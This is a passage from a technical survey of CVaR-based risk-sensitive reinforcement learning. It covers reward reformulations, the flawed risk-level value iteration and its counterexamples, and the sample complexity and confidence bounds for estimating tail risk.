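Suppose a programmer stores V in a table, caps b at 100, and correctly starts from −b⁺. With γ = 0.9, the largest absolute entry is 100 at first, at most 90 after one sweep and at most 81 after two. After 66 sweeps every entry is within 0.1 of zero, and the programmer can no longer use the table to tell good actions from bad ones. In the exact recursion, b grows by a factor of 1/γ at each step, which offsets the shrinkage, but the cap stops that growth. The collapse affects infinite-horizon methods that rely on repeated updates to find the answer, including the obvious extension of Q-learning, but not episodes of fixed length in which the agent actually receives the final reward.

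### A reward at every step

Muni and colleagues remove the problem with a change of variable. They define

U(s, b) = b⁺ + V(s, b)

The first term is the shortfall if the agent collected no more reward, and the second is the negative of the smallest expected final shortfall. U is therefore the expected reduction in the shortfall over the rest of the episode. It is bounded because the rest of the episode cannot change the shortfall by more than the largest possible return.

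To find the equation for U, substitute V = U − b⁺ into the equation for V. The next state then contributes the term −γ(b′)⁺, which equals −(b − r)⁺ because b′ = (b − r)/γ. Moving b⁺ to the other side gives

U(s, b) = max over a of E[ b⁺ − (b − r)⁺ + γU(s′, b′) ]

This is an ordinary Bellman equation with a reward of b⁺ − (b − r)⁺ at each step, the amount by which that step reduces the shortfall. It treats the original reward r in four ways:

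- If the agent is below the threshold, a positive reward counts up to the size of the gap and any excess counts for nothing.
- If it is below the threshold, a penalty counts in full.
- If it is at or above the threshold, a positive reward counts for nothing.
- If it is at or above the threshold, a penalty counts only to the extent that it exceeds the surplus.

In the coin example with y = 7, if the coin pays 0, b stays at 7. The gamble then adds 0 or 7, because the last unit of the 8 is surplus, and its average of 3.5 beats the safe 3. If the coin pays 4, that adds 4 and b falls to 3. The safe payment then adds 3, while the gamble adds only 1.5 on average. Hence U = 0.5 × (0 + 3.5) + 0.5 × (4 + 3) = 5.25. The CVaR is y + (U − y⁺)/α = 7 + (5.25 − 7)/0.5 = 3.5, as before.

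Muni and colleagues illustrate the difference with a short trajectory in which γ = 0.5 and the threshold starts at 0.

| Step | Original reward | b before the step | Classical reward | New reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | −3 | −2 | 0 | −1 |
| 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The first reward creates a surplus, which offsets two of the three units of the penalty at step 2. The discounted sum of the new rewards is −0.5 + 0.25 = −0.25, which equals the change in the shortfall over the whole trajectory. After step 4 the agent stays forever in a final state that gives no reward, and b doubles at every step. Because the trajectory never ends, the agent never receives the classical reward, which comes only at the end.

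The new operator reduces the distance between any two bounded functions to at most γ times its previous value, because it adds the same step rewards to both and the results differ only in the discounted term. Value iteration therefore converges to the true U from any bounded initial function, including zero. This stage involves no approximation, and the optimal policies are the same as in Bäuerle and Ott's formulation.

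### Clipping and rounding the extra variable

Repeated division by γ makes b grow quickly. At γ = 0.9, if the agent earns no further reward, b is about ten times as large after 22 steps. This growth is harmless because U stops changing when b is large in either direction. Let M be the largest reward in absolute terms divided by 1 − γ, so that every return lies between −M and M. If b is at least M, no possible return exceeds the threshold, so every reward counts in full, U is the best expected return, and the agent is risk-neutral. If b is at most −M, no possible return falls short, so U is zero and the agent is indifferent. The algorithm can therefore clip b to the interval from −M to M without error.

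Muni and colleagues place b on an even grid with spacing Δ within the interval. The updated b usually falls between two grid points, so the algorithm must round it. They assume that no reward is positive, so a larger b leaves a smaller surplus to absorb penalties, and U never increases with b. Rounding b up at every step therefore gives a lower bound on U, and rounding it down gives an upper bound.

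Subtracting a constant from every reward can make a task with positive rewards meet the assumption, and it shifts every discounted return by the same amount. The deduction must continue at every step after the task reaches its final state, or the change would favour short episodes. If no reward in a task is negative, rounding up and rounding down swap roles.

Both bounds on U are within γΔ/(1 − γ) of the true value. The outer formula divides U by α, so the error in CVaR can be as large as

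γΔ / ((1 − γ)α)

If the model is correct, the policy that comes with the lower bound is guaranteed to have a true CVaR at least as high as that bound.

The factor 1/α makes the worst-case guarantee weak at small α, where CVaR matters most. In Muni and colleagues' experiments, γ is 0.9 and the grid has 5,000 points between −110 and 110, a spacing of 0.044. The error is guaranteed to be at most about 0.4 at α = 1, but this bound rises to about 8 at α = 0.05 and 40 at α = 0.01, in a task where every return lies between −100 and 0. Lowering the bound to 1 at α = 0.01 would take about 200,000 grid points. Actual errors can be much smaller, and when they refined the grid, the upper and lower curves approached a reference solution computed with 10,000 points.

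### Q-learning with every threshold at once

Value iteration needs the transition probabilities. Q-learning instead estimates the value of each action in each state from experience, and Muni and colleagues adapt it to the enlarged state. The agent does not have to visit every state with every remaining threshold b, as it would in a naive version, because b does not affect the environment. Once the agent has observed a state, an action, a reward and the next state, it can compute what the step reward and the new b would have been for any starting b.

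Their algorithm therefore updates all the thresholds on the grid after each observed step. They prove that it converges to the solution of the rounded problem if the step sizes decline at a suitable rate and the agent tries every action in every original state infinitely often. The agent does not have to visit every combination of state and threshold. Memory use still grows with the grid. For a task with 20 cells and four actions, the algorithm needs 400,000 entries with 5,000 thresholds, compared with 80 for ordinary Q-learning.

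### The crater experiments

Muni and colleagues tested both algorithms on a four-by-five grid where a robot has to reach a goal. Each step uses 1 unit of fuel, or 10 in a crater cell. The robot moves in the intended direction with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips, usually sideways. The researchers ran each algorithm with ten random seeds and trained Q-learning for 75,000 episodes per run. They then extracted policies for risk levels between 0.01 and 1 from the resulting tables, without retraining, and simulated each policy 10,000 times.

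As α fell, the lower tail of the returns shrank and the robot entered the crater less often. At small α, both algorithms achieved a higher CVaR than the policy that maximises the mean. When α was between roughly 0.5 and 0.6, the policies switched from a corridor along the bottom of the grid to a longer, safer route. In this range, the Q-learning results varied more between runs and differed slightly from those of value iteration, while elsewhere the two agreed closely. This is expected, since a small estimation error can change which of two routes with nearly equal scores ranks higher.

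The robot minimises discounted penalties rather than the number of crater entries. At γ = 0.9, entering a crater after ten steps lowers the return by only about 3.5, so the robot has less reason to avoid a late accident than an early one. A designer who considers both equally bad would need a discount factor closer to 1, but that would raise the bound on the rounding error, which grows with 1/(1 − γ).

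The experiments confirm that the algorithms work on a small problem with an easily explored state space. Muni and colleagues compared their agents with a risk-neutral policy, not with an agent that receives the classical final reward, so the experiments do not measure how much the step-by-step reward speeds up learning. Exploration was also easy. The probability of a random action was set to fall from 1 to 0.1 over 100 million steps, so unless episodes averaged more than 1,000 steps, the agent was still acting largely at random when training ended.

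Muni and colleagues expect the larger gains to come from neural networks, which could take b as a continuous input and so remove the need for the grid and the restriction on the sign of the rewards. They have not yet tested this. The contraction property would not guarantee convergence with a neural network, because updating the network's weights for one state and threshold also changes its estimates for others.

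## Can the state record the risk level instead?

The remaining threshold b is measured in units of reward, so its range depends on the task, and a grid that suits one task may be useless for another. The risk level always lies between 0 and 1, so the same grid works for every task. Godbout and Durand count this as the practical appeal of recording the current risk level instead. The risk level is enough to compute the CVaR of a fixed policy, but an algorithm that uses it to search for the best policy can overstate the achievable CVaR and choose the wrong actions. From 2015 many researchers believed it was also enough to find the best policy, until a counterexample appeared in 2023.

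### Splitting the tail between branches

The method rests on the risk-level decomposition, a formula due to Georg Pflug and Alois Pichler. Suppose the first step leads to state s′ with probability p(s′), and write R | s′ for the return of the episodes that pass through s′. Then

CVaR_α(R) = min over ξ of Σ p(s′) ξ(s′) CVaR_{αξ(s′)}(R | s′)

with 0 ≤ ξ(s′) ≤ 1/α and Σ p(s′) ξ(s′) = 1. The multiplier ξ is the one from the dual form, now applied to the first transition.

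The overall tail, meaning the worst fraction α of all episodes, includes some episodes from each branch. The new risk level αξ(s′) is the fraction of the episodes in branch s′ that belong to this tail, and p(s′)ξ(s′) is the branch's share of the tail. The overall CVaR is the average of the branches' tail averages, weighted by these shares. Minimizing over ξ gives the right split, because any other split replaces some bad episodes with better ones and raises the average.

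In the coin example at α = 0.5, the policy that gambles only after a 0 returns 0 or 8 after a 0 and 7 after a 4. Its tail consists of the 0s and half of the 7s, so the risk level is 0.5 in both branches, each ξ is 1, and the formula gives 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 7 = 3.5. The policy "always safe" returns 3 after a 0 and 7 after a 4, so its tail consists of all of the 3s and none of the 7s. Its risk level therefore rises to 1 after a 0 and falls to 0 after a 4.

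Hau and colleagues prove the formula in a few lines from the dual form. The adversary first chooses the total probability of each next state. Once those totals are fixed, its choices in one branch don't affect its choices in another, so each branch becomes a separate CVaR problem with its own risk level.

### Value iteration on state and risk level

Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, turned the decomposition into an algorithm. They work with costs; in terms of returns, with β for the current risk level, their Bellman equation is

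W(s, β) = max over a of min over ξ of Σ P(s′ | s, a) ξ(s′) [r + γW(s′, βξ(s′))]

where P(s′ | s, a) is the probability of moving to s′ and ξ must satisfy the same limits as before, with β in place of α. One update of W(s, β) has four steps:

1. For each action, the adversary considers every permitted way of reweighting the next states.
2. Each reweighting gives each next state a new risk level, βξ(s′).
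3. The algorithm looks up the value of each next state at its new level, and the adversary picks the reweighting with the lowest weighted sum.
4. The agent takes the action for which this lowest sum is highest.

When acting, the agent starts at β = α. After every transition, it multiplies β by the ξ that the adversary assigned to the state the agent reached. A move to a bad state usually has ξ above 1, so β rises and the agent becomes less risk-averse. At β = 1 the adversary can no longer change the transition probabilities, and the agent maximises the mean from then on.

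Since β is continuous, Chow and colleagues compute W only at a finite set of levels and interpolate the product βW(s, β), rather than W itself, between them. For a discrete distribution, β times CVaR_β is the probability-weighted sum of the worst outcomes, which is piecewise linear in β. For the gamble between 0 and 8, it is zero up to β = 0.5 and then rises linearly to 4, while the CVaR itself follows the curve 8 − 4/β. The product is also convex in β, which makes the adversary's problem a linear programme. A straight line between two points on a convex function never lies below the function between those points, so for returns the interpolation can only raise the value.

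The risk levels are spaced logarithmically, so each is a fixed multiple of the one before and the grid is finest near zero. The interpolation error vanishes as this multiple approaches 1 and the lowest positive level approaches 0. Each sweep of the operator also shrinks the distance between any two value functions by a factor of γ, so value iteration converges from any bounded starting point.

Besides convergence, Chow and colleagues claimed to prove that the limit W(s, β) is the best static CVaR that any history-dependent policy can achieve from s at level β, and that the actions that attain the maximum form an optimal policy. One run would then solve the problem for every starting state and risk level.

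### A budget for model error, and a grid of obstacles

The 2015 paper also extended CVaR's protection against model errors from whole episodes to single transitions. Suppose an adversary can multiply the transition probabilities at every step, as long as the product of the multipliers along any episode never exceeds 1/α. Chow and colleagues proved that the lowest mean return the adversary can cause equals the static CVaR at level α.

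The changing risk level tracks this budget. At α = 0.05, the adversary starts with a factor of 20. If it multiplies the probability of the first transition by 4, the risk level rises to 0.2 and a factor of 5 remains. This result is for a fixed policy, and the later refutation does not contradict it.

The experiment used a grid of 64 by 53 cells with 80 obstacles. A vehicle receives a penalty of 1 per move until it reaches its destination, and hitting an obstacle carries a penalty of 40 and ends the run. The vehicle moves to a random neighbouring cell with probability 0.05. The algorithm used 21 risk levels for 3,312 states and took about two hours.

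A robustness test compared a risk-averse policy, computed at α = 0.11, with a risk-neutral one. Both were computed on the original map and then run on 20 altered maps, in which each obstacle had been moved to a neighbouring cell with probability 0.5. Over 400 runs, the risk-neutral policy failed more than 120 times and the risk-averse policy failed 5 times. On successful runs, the risk-averse policy had an average cost of 18.9, about 4% higher than the risk-neutral policy's 18.1.

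That is a large gain for a small loss, but it doesn't test the theorems. At α = 0.11, they cover changes that multiply an episode's probability by up to about nine. An obstacle that lands on the planned route causes a much bigger change, because it raises the probability of a crash from almost zero to nearly one. Many policies that fall short of the best CVaR can also beat a risk-neutral policy.

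### Who moves first

Hau and colleagues located the error in the step from evaluating a policy to optimising it. The correct problem is

max over policies of min over ξ of (the weighted sum of CVaRs)

The agent commits to a policy, and the adversary then reweights. Value iteration solves a different problem:

min over ξ of max over policies of (the same sum)

Here the adversary reweights first, and the agent chooses its later actions after inferring that reweighting from the risk level in its state. The agent never does worse by moving second, so the second expression is at least as large as the first. Chow and colleagues treated the two as equal at the end of the induction step in their proof.

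The counterexample has a single decision and uses α = 0.5. The initial state is state 1 or state 2 with equal probability. In state 1, action a₁ gives a reward of −50 with probability 0.4 and 100 with probability 0.6, while action a₂ always gives 0. State 2 has one action, which gives a reward of 10.

The best achievable CVaR is 0, which a₂ attains because the worse half of its episodes all return 0. With a₁, the returns are −50 in 20% of episodes, 10 in 50% and 100 in 30%, so the CVaR is (0.2 × (−50) + 0.3 × 10)/0.5 = −14. Randomising between the two actions cannot help, because the CVaR of a mixture of distributions is never above the weighted average of their CVaRs.

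For value iteration, let w be state 1's share of the tail. With these probabilities, w is also the risk level in state 1, and 1 − w is the risk level in state 2. The table shows the weighted sum for each action.

| Share w of state 1 | With a₁ | With a₂ | Higher of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.4 | −14 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.6 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 22 | 2 | 22 |
| 1 | 40 | 0 | 40 |

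If the agent commits to an action first, the adversary picks the lowest number in that action's column. This is −14 for a₁ and 0 for a₂, so the agent does best with a₂. Value iteration instead takes the lowest number in the last column, which is 4, but no policy achieves a CVaR of 4.

The last row explains the discrepancy. Against an agent that always takes a₂ in state 1, the adversary should put the whole tail there, which raises the risk level in state 1 to 1. But at that level the value table contains the mean of a₁, which is 40, even though this agent would still take a₂. The algorithm's adversary therefore chooses w = 0.6 instead. A finer grid of risk levels does not remove the error, since this calculation uses no grid.

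The same flaw appears in the coin example. At α = 0.5, the sum is lowest when the risk level is 0.8 after a 0 and 0.2 after a 4. At level 0.8, the safe payment and the gamble both have a CVaR of 3, so value iteration gives 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 7 = 3.8, but the best policy achieves only 3.5.

### When the policy is wrong too

In both of these examples two actions tie at the critical risk level, so a lucky tie-break still gives the best policy. Hau and colleagues added a second example in which no tie-break helps. States 1 and 2 are again equally likely, and state 2 pays 200. State 1 has three actions:

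- a₁ is the biggest gamble. Its reported scores are those of a payment of 600 with probability 0.75 and −600 otherwise.
- a₂ pays 0 for certain.
- a₃ pays −100 or 400 with equal probability.

At α = 0.5, a₃ is the best choice. The worse half of its episodes consists of the −100s and half of the 200s, so its CVaR is 50, while a₁ and a₂ each have a CVaR of 0. Value iteration computes a value of 100 and selects a₁ or a₂.

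A table that compares actions at one common risk level can never select a₃, because a₃ is not the best action in state 1 at any single level. Up to 0.5, a₃ has a CVaR of −100 and a₂ is better. Above 0.5, a₁ is better. But a₃ does better than a₂ against the adversary, which chooses a different split of the tail for each action. Against a₂, it takes the whole tail from state 1, at level 1, and the agent gets 0. Against a₃, it takes half of the tail from each state, because the 400s are better for the agent than the 200s, and the agent gets 0.5 × (−100) + 0.5 × 200 = 50.

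The loss has no upper limit, since raising the stakes of a₁ can make the selected policy arbitrarily bad. Hau and colleagues also show that, for any α strictly between 0 and 1, the method fails on a variant of the example.

### The algorithms that inherited the error

Several later methods adopted the faulty equation or the associated claim of optimality. Hau and colleagues list Stanko and Macek's faster version of the algorithm, Chapman and co-workers' safety analysis of dynamic systems, and Jin and co-workers' motion planner for automated vehicles, all from 2019. They also list Ding and Feinberg's 2022 work on computing optimal CVaR policies. In 2021, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes extended the approach to agents that are unsure which model is correct.

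Chapman and co-workers had hinted that the exchange might fail. Hau and colleagues suspect that others missed the failure because the recursion works for evaluating any fixed policy, and many checks would therefore have given correct results. They credit comments by Yinlam Chow, first author of the 2015 paper, with inspiring their work.

This overestimate is awkward for safety work because a designer who trusts the reported value will expect a better tail than the agent delivers. The reported value is never below the best achievable CVaR, and interpolation can only raise it, so simulation provides a simple check. If the returned policy achieves the reported value in simulated episodes, up to sampling error, it is optimal. If it achieves less, the policy may be suboptimal, or it may be optimal and the bound loose, as in the coin example with the lucky tie-break.

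### The evaluation gap

Godbout and Durand examine why a policy's reported value can differ from its true CVaR. They study risk-dependent policies, which choose an action based on the state and the current risk level, and call this difference the CVaR evaluation gap. They prove that the gap is never negative and is always zero for a Markov policy.

Their explanation compares two adversaries. In the definition of CVaR, the adversary reweights whole episodes. In the recursion, it reweights one transition at a time, and each reweighting changes the risk level that the agent sees. The gap is zero exactly when some worst-case reweighting of whole episodes can be broken down into single steps. That requires a risk level for every point in every episode, subject to three conditions:

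- The level starts at α and ends at α times the multiplier of the whole episode.
- At each step, the average of the next levels, weighted by the original transition probabilities, equals the current level.
- At each level, the policy must choose the action that the agent actually took in that episode.

In the three-action example at α = 0.5, value iteration can return the policy that takes a₁ at levels above 0.5 and a₂ otherwise. The recursion's adversary leaves the level at 0.5 in both states, so the agent takes a₂ in state 1. The reported value is 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 200 = 100. The actual returns are 0 and 200, and the whole tail comes from state 1, so the true CVaR is 0, which is 100 less than the reported value. The first two conditions therefore require a level of 1 in state 1. But this policy takes a₁ at level 1, and the tail episodes contain a₂, so the conditions contradict each other.

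Other risk-dependent policies have no gap between reported value and true CVaR. Godbout and Durand analyze one that takes a₃ at risk levels of 0.5 and above and a₂ at lower levels. Both values are 50, the best achievable. The enlarged state can therefore represent the best policy for α = 0.5 and evaluate it correctly, but value iteration does not choose it because another policy has an inflated score of 100.

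A possible fix is to search only among policies without a gap, but nobody yet knows how to do that efficiently. Godbout and Durand leave open whether every history-dependent policy has a gap-free counterpart, and whether one can detect a gap without computing the CVaR from whole episodes, which the recursion was supposed to avoid.

### One risk level, three best actions

Godbout and Durand use the same example to prove that even a perfect search could not find the promised single policy for all risk levels. The best action in state 1 is a₂ when the starting α is below 0.375, a₃ when it is between 0.375 and 0.6875, and a₁ when it is higher. The table also lists the risk level that each optimal policy has on arrival in state 1, and the remaining threshold b that an agent would have there if it recorded the accumulated reward.

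| Starting α | Best action in state 1 | CVaR | Risk level in state 1 | Remaining threshold b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | a₂ | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.5 | a₃ | 50 | 0.5 | 200 |
| 0.75 | a₁ | 133.3 | 0.5 | 600 |

An agent that sees only "state 1, risk level 0.5" cannot tell which of the three actions to take, because the right one depends on the starting α, which can't be recovered from the current risk level. Godbout and Durand therefore advise training a separate policy for each target risk level.

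The accumulated-reward method avoids the problem because the three situations have different thresholds. With b = 0, a₂ leaves no shortfall. With b = 200, the average shortfall is 200 for a₂, 150 for a₃ and 200 for a₁. With b = 600, it is 600 for a₂, 450 for a₃ and 300 for a₁. One table over all values of b therefore works for every starting α. Godbout and Durand describe accumulated-reward methods as tied to a single risk level, which is true of a run with one fixed threshold but not of a table that covers all thresholds.

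More fundamentally, the threshold formula has no adversary, only two maximisations that can be done in either order. Hau and colleagues point out that their counterexamples therefore do not affect the accumulated-reward methods.

### Why the recursion works for VaR

VaR also has a risk-level recursion, and this one does find the best policy. In the form that Hau and colleagues prove,

VaR_α(R) = max over levels of min over s′ of VaR_{α(s′)}(R | s′)

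where each level α(s′) lies between 0 and 1 and the levels average to α, weighted by p(s′).

The VaR at level α is at least a target return z if at most a fraction α of all episodes fall short of z. One can divide this allowance among the branches, one for each next state s′, letting a fraction α(s′) of the episodes through s′ fall short. For a given division, the highest target that every branch can meet is the lowest of the branches' VaRs, each taken at its own level α(s′). The best division makes this lowest VaR as high as possible. A branch with α(s′) = 1 may fall short every time, so it doesn't limit the target.

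Dividing the allowance is a maximisation, like the agent's choice of policy, so the two can be done in either order. The minimum over next states is not a problem either, because the agent chooses its action separately in each state and can raise the value of each branch independently. For CVaR, however, the split of the tail minimises the value that the agent is trying to maximise.

In the coin example at α = 0.5, the best division allows half of the episodes in each branch to fall short. The gamble then reaches 8 after a 0 and 12 after a 4. The lower number, 8, is the VaR of always gambling and the highest VaR of the four policies. The same argument works over any number of steps if the state includes the agent's current allowance.

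Li, Zhong and Brandeau published nearly the same recursion for quantiles in 2022. Hau and colleagues later corrected it for cases where the quantile is not unique, as for policy A at α = 0.2. The recursion above gives the upper end of the range of possible quantiles. To get the lower end, the allowances must average to strictly less than α.

A correct recursion for VaR does not solve the CVaR problem. In the coin example, always gambling has the highest VaR but the lowest CVaR. Luo and Delage do, however, use VaR gradients to speed up CVaR learning.

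## How many episodes does it take to estimate CVaR and to learn a good policy?

In most real tasks the transition probabilities are unknown, so the agent, or whoever tests it, must estimate CVaR from sampled episodes. At α = 0.05, CVaR is an average over the worst 5% of outcomes, and the other 95% of episodes do little more than show where that tail begins. Estimating a policy's CVaR therefore usually takes many more episodes than estimating its mean. An agent that is still looking for a good policy needs these extra episodes for every policy it considers.

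### The sample estimate

To estimate the CVaR of a fixed policy, run it N times, sort the returns and average the worst αN of them. If αN is not a whole number, the last episode in the tail counts only in part. Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula gives the same number when a sample average replaces the expectation:

Ĉ = max over y of { y − (1/(αN)) Σ (y − Rᵢ)⁺ }

This estimate is optimistic on average. If y is the true VaR, the expected value of the expression in braces is the true CVaR. But the estimate uses the y that maximizes the expression on the current batch, and that maximum is never below the expression's value at the true VaR.

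Policy A from the earlier examples has a CVaR of −9 at α = 0.2. In a batch of five episodes, the tail is the single worst return. The return of −20 is missing from 59% of these batches, and the estimate averages about −5.9 instead of −9. This bias vanishes as the number of episodes N grows.

For large N, the estimate is approximately normal around the true value, with variance

Var(Ĉ) ≈ Var[(q − R)⁺] / (α²N)

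where q is the VaR. Deo and Murthy (2021), in *Efficient Black-Box Importance Sampling for VaR and CVaR Estimation*, use this result, stated for losses, to show that the number of samples needed for a given relative accuracy grows roughly as 1/α.

A small rearrangement makes the formula easier to read. Let m and s be the mean and standard deviation of the shortfall q − R among the tail episodes. The variance is then

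(s² + (1 − α)m²) / (αN)

The denominator is the number of tail episodes. The s² term comes from the spread within the tail, and the m² term comes from estimating the quantile from the same batch. Treating the tail episodes as an ordinary sample gives a standard error of s/√(αN), which omits the m² term.

With normally distributed returns, a standard deviation of 1, N = 400 and α = 0.05, the correct standard error of the CVaR estimate is about 0.12, while the shortcut gives 0.08. The standard error of the mean is 0.05. Estimating CVaR as precisely as the mean takes about six times as many episodes at α = 0.05, and about 21 times as many at α = 0.01.

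### A rare disaster in a batch of 400

Normal returns are an easy case because even their worst values lie close together. Suppose instead that each episode also has a 0.002 probability of a failure that lowers the return by 1,000. With N = 400 and α = 0.05, the sampled tail contains 20 episodes. Failures make up 4% of the true tail, so they lower the CVaR by about 40 but the mean by only 2.

About 45% of batches contain no failures (0.998⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 0.45). Each failure takes one of the 20 places in the tail and lowers the estimate by about 50. Failures therefore lower the estimate by 0 in 45% of batches, about 50 in 36%, and 100 or more in the remaining 19%. The average reduction across batches is the correct 40, although no single batch gives that value.

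The standard error from this source alone is about 45, which is larger than the effect. A batch without a failure does not reveal this, because its tail looks narrow and its estimated standard error is also small. It takes about 1,500 episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, and about 50,000 to reduce the standard error to 4.

### Confidence bounds for a finite batch

The normal approximation is justified only as N grows, so it may be inaccurate when the tail holds 20 episodes. A finite-sample bound holds at any N but requires an assumption about the range of the returns. *Large deviations bounds for estimating conditional value-at-risk* (Brown, 2007) proved that for bounded variables the probability of a given error falls exponentially with the number of samples. *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk* (Thomas and Learned-Miller, 2019) derived bounds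 that are tighter in most cases.

For safety, the useful bound is a floor, a number that the true CVaR exceeds with probability at least 1 − δ. Thomas and Learned-Miller build theirs on the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality, which limits how far the sample's distribution can be from the true one. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true probability of a return at or below any given value exceeds the observed fraction by no more than

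ε = √(ln(1/δ) / (2N))

The floor is the CVaR in the worst case that this allows, where a probability of ε is moved from the best returns to the lowest possible return.

With N = 400 and δ = 0.05, ε is about 0.061, which is more than the whole tail at α = 0.05, so the floor is the lowest possible return regardless of the data. The floor rises above that value only after about 600 episodes. If the lowest possible return is 1,000 below the ordinary tail, getting the floor to within 40 of the estimate takes roughly 750,000 episodes. The normal approximation gives about 1,350, but that batch would contain two or three failures, too few for the approximation to be trustworthy.

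The two floors need different assumptions. Thomas's 2020 erratum to the 2019 paper, *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata*, explains that Brown's version requires a continuous distribution with known limits on both sides. The newer one, translated to returns, requires only a known lowest return. However, its margin grows as 1/α, compared with 1/√α for Brown's, so neither is always better. With the constant that Wang and colleagues quote for Brown's inequality, the margin is √(5 ln(3/δ)/(αN)) times the range of the returns. In the example with 400 episodes, this is slightly more than the entire range, so Brown's floor is also uninformative.

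Later papers derive bounds under other assumptions. *Concentration bounds for CVaR estimation* (2020) covers unbounded variables. For heavy tails, it truncates the sample and assumes a limit on one of the distribution's moments. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) bounds the CVaR of one variable by the CVaR of a second, simpler one, given a limit on how much their distributions differ. Thomas and Learned-Miller's bounds are a special case. In a simulation, the paper uses a truncated normal distribution to bound the CVaR of a truncated mixture of normals. A tester could in principle use a fast simulator this way, but would need to know how much it differs from the real task, which is hardest to determine in the tail.

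### Making rare episodes common

A tester who controls the simulator can use importance sampling to make bad episodes more frequent. This method draws episodes from an altered distribution and multiplies each episode's contribution by the ratio of its true probability to its probability under the altered distribution.

Suppose the altered simulator produces the failure with probability 0.1 instead of 0.002. A batch of 400 episodes then contains about 40 failures, each with a weight of 0.02. The standard error of the failure's effect on the CVaR falls from about 45 to about 6 for the same number of episodes.

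The hard part is finding an alteration that makes the right episodes more likely. If it makes one kind of crash common and another ten times rarer, each crash of the second kind gets a weight of ten, and the estimate becomes more erratic than it was without the alteration. *Computation of VaR and CVaR using stochastic approximations and unconstrained importance sampling* (2008) notes that with some standard alterations, the estimate's variance rises as the event gets rarer and can be infinite. Its algorithm adapts the alteration as samples arrive. It begins at a milder risk level and moves gradually to the target, because starting in the far tail would leave it almost no useful samples.

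Deo and Murthy also use milder events as a guide to rarer ones. They draw the simulation's random inputs from their ordinary distribution, then stretch each draw, stretching its largest components the most. The idea is that inputs that cause extreme losses resemble magnified versions of inputs that cause moderately large losses. Their method requires the inputs' probability density, but it can treat the loss as a black box. They prove that the number of samples needed for a given relative accuracy grows more slowly than any power of 1/α.

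The proof assumes that the loss grows like a power of the inputs when they are scaled up, which rules out any task with bounded returns. For example, the theorem does not cover a robot that loses at most 1,000 in a crash, however strong the wind, although the method may still help there.

To find starting situations in which a learned agent is likely to fail, *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018) trains a predictor on the failures of weaker agents, such as earlier versions from the same training run. Weaker agents fail more often, so they provide enough examples to learn from. The method then concentrates testing on the situations the predictor flags and weights the results to keep the estimated failure rate unbiased. On humanoid control and simulated driving, this was several orders of magnitude faster than plain sampling and took minutes to hours instead of days. The method estimates a failure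 probability p, not a CVaR, but if a failure reduces the return by a fixed amount c and p is below α, it lowers the CVaR by roughly pc/α. The method can miss failures that only the final agent has.

### Extrapolating the tail

If the episodes come from logs or a physical robot, nobody can make failures more frequent. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maxima and minima, offers another way to get more out of the same data. For a wide class of distributions, the shortfalls below a sufficiently low threshold u approximately follow a generalised Pareto distribution. This has two parameters, a scale σ and a shape ξ, where a larger ξ means a heavier tail. The "peaks over threshold" method fits the two parameters to all the returns below u, including many that are too mild to belong to the CVaR tail, and reads the CVaR off the fitted curve:

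CVaR_α ≈ u − (σ/(1 − ξ)) × [1 + (k^ξ − 1)/ξ]

Here k is the fraction of returns below u divided by α, and ξ is between 0 and 1.

A threshold u too close to the middle of the distribution biases the estimate because the Pareto shape fits badly, while one too far out leaves few returns and makes the estimate noisy. Troop, Godin and Yu (2021), in *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR*, derived estimates of the bias and subtracted them, which allows a threshold closer to the middle. They tested the method at α = 0.002 on 15 heavy-tailed distributions, with 1,000 samples of each. With 5,000 returns, the plain estimate averages only the worst 10. Their automatic rule for choosing u kept, on average, between 4% and 20% of the returns, or 200 to 1,000, for the fit. The corrected estimate had the lowest root-mean-square error except in a few cases with 5,000 returns.

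They also derived confidence intervals, which contained the true CVaR close to the nominal 95% of the time for most distributions tested. In the worst case, a distribution whose tail approaches the Pareto shape slowly, the interval contained the true CVaR only 73% of the time, even with 50,000 returns. A user could not reliably detect this problem from a single batch.

Small errors in ξ change the CVaR estimate a lot. If u = −10, σ = 5, α = 0.002, and one return in ten falls below u, the formula gives a CVaR of about −97 for ξ = 0.4 and about −141 for ξ = 0.5. An error of 0.1 is not unusual, since a maximum-likelihood estimate of ξ from 500 returns below u has a standard error of roughly 0.06.

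Troop and colleagues assume a continuous, heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean. Market losses may fit this description, but many reinforcement learning tasks do not. For example, the failure with a loss of 1,000 is a separate event rather than a worse version of an ordinary bad episode. Until it happens, a curve fitted to slow runs and near misses gives no information about it.

The main tests of extreme-value estimates in reinforcement learning come from finance. *Catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning with extreme-value-theory-based policy gradients* (2024) used them to train policies, with an automatic method for choosing the threshold because it must be chosen again at every update. Pérez Mendoza and Godin (2026) extended the approach to neural networks in *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning*. They trained a network at α = 0.001 to hedge an option on a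 stock whose price occasionally jumps, and compared the extreme-value estimate with the plain one using the same network and training data.

Over four training runs, the extreme-value version improved faster for about 15 passes through the data, but after 20 the two had similar CVaRs on validation data. On 100,000 fresh price paths, the two policies were also nearly indistinguishable. A difference appeared on 3,000 paths selected because the option's payoff was in its top 0.1%:

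| Hedging loss on the selected paths | Plain CVaR estimate | Extreme-value estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 17.49 | 10.03 |
| 95th percentile | 49.22 | 35.46 |
| Maximum | 114.27 | 84.36 |

Pérez Mendoza and Godin found the same pattern when they trained on 50,000 to 400,000 paths. They caution that this is not an equal reduction in overall risk. The selection depends on the option's payoff rather than on either policy's own worst results, so it does not measure the CVaR that both policies were trained on. For that CVaR, the evidence supports faster early training but not a better final policy.

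### Learning while exploring

So far the policy has been fixed. An agent that learns has to decide which actions to try, and theorists score this by regret. If the best possible CVaR is C* and the agent plays policy πₖ in episode k, its regret over K episodes is

Regret(K) = Σₖ [C* − CVaR_α(R under πₖ)]

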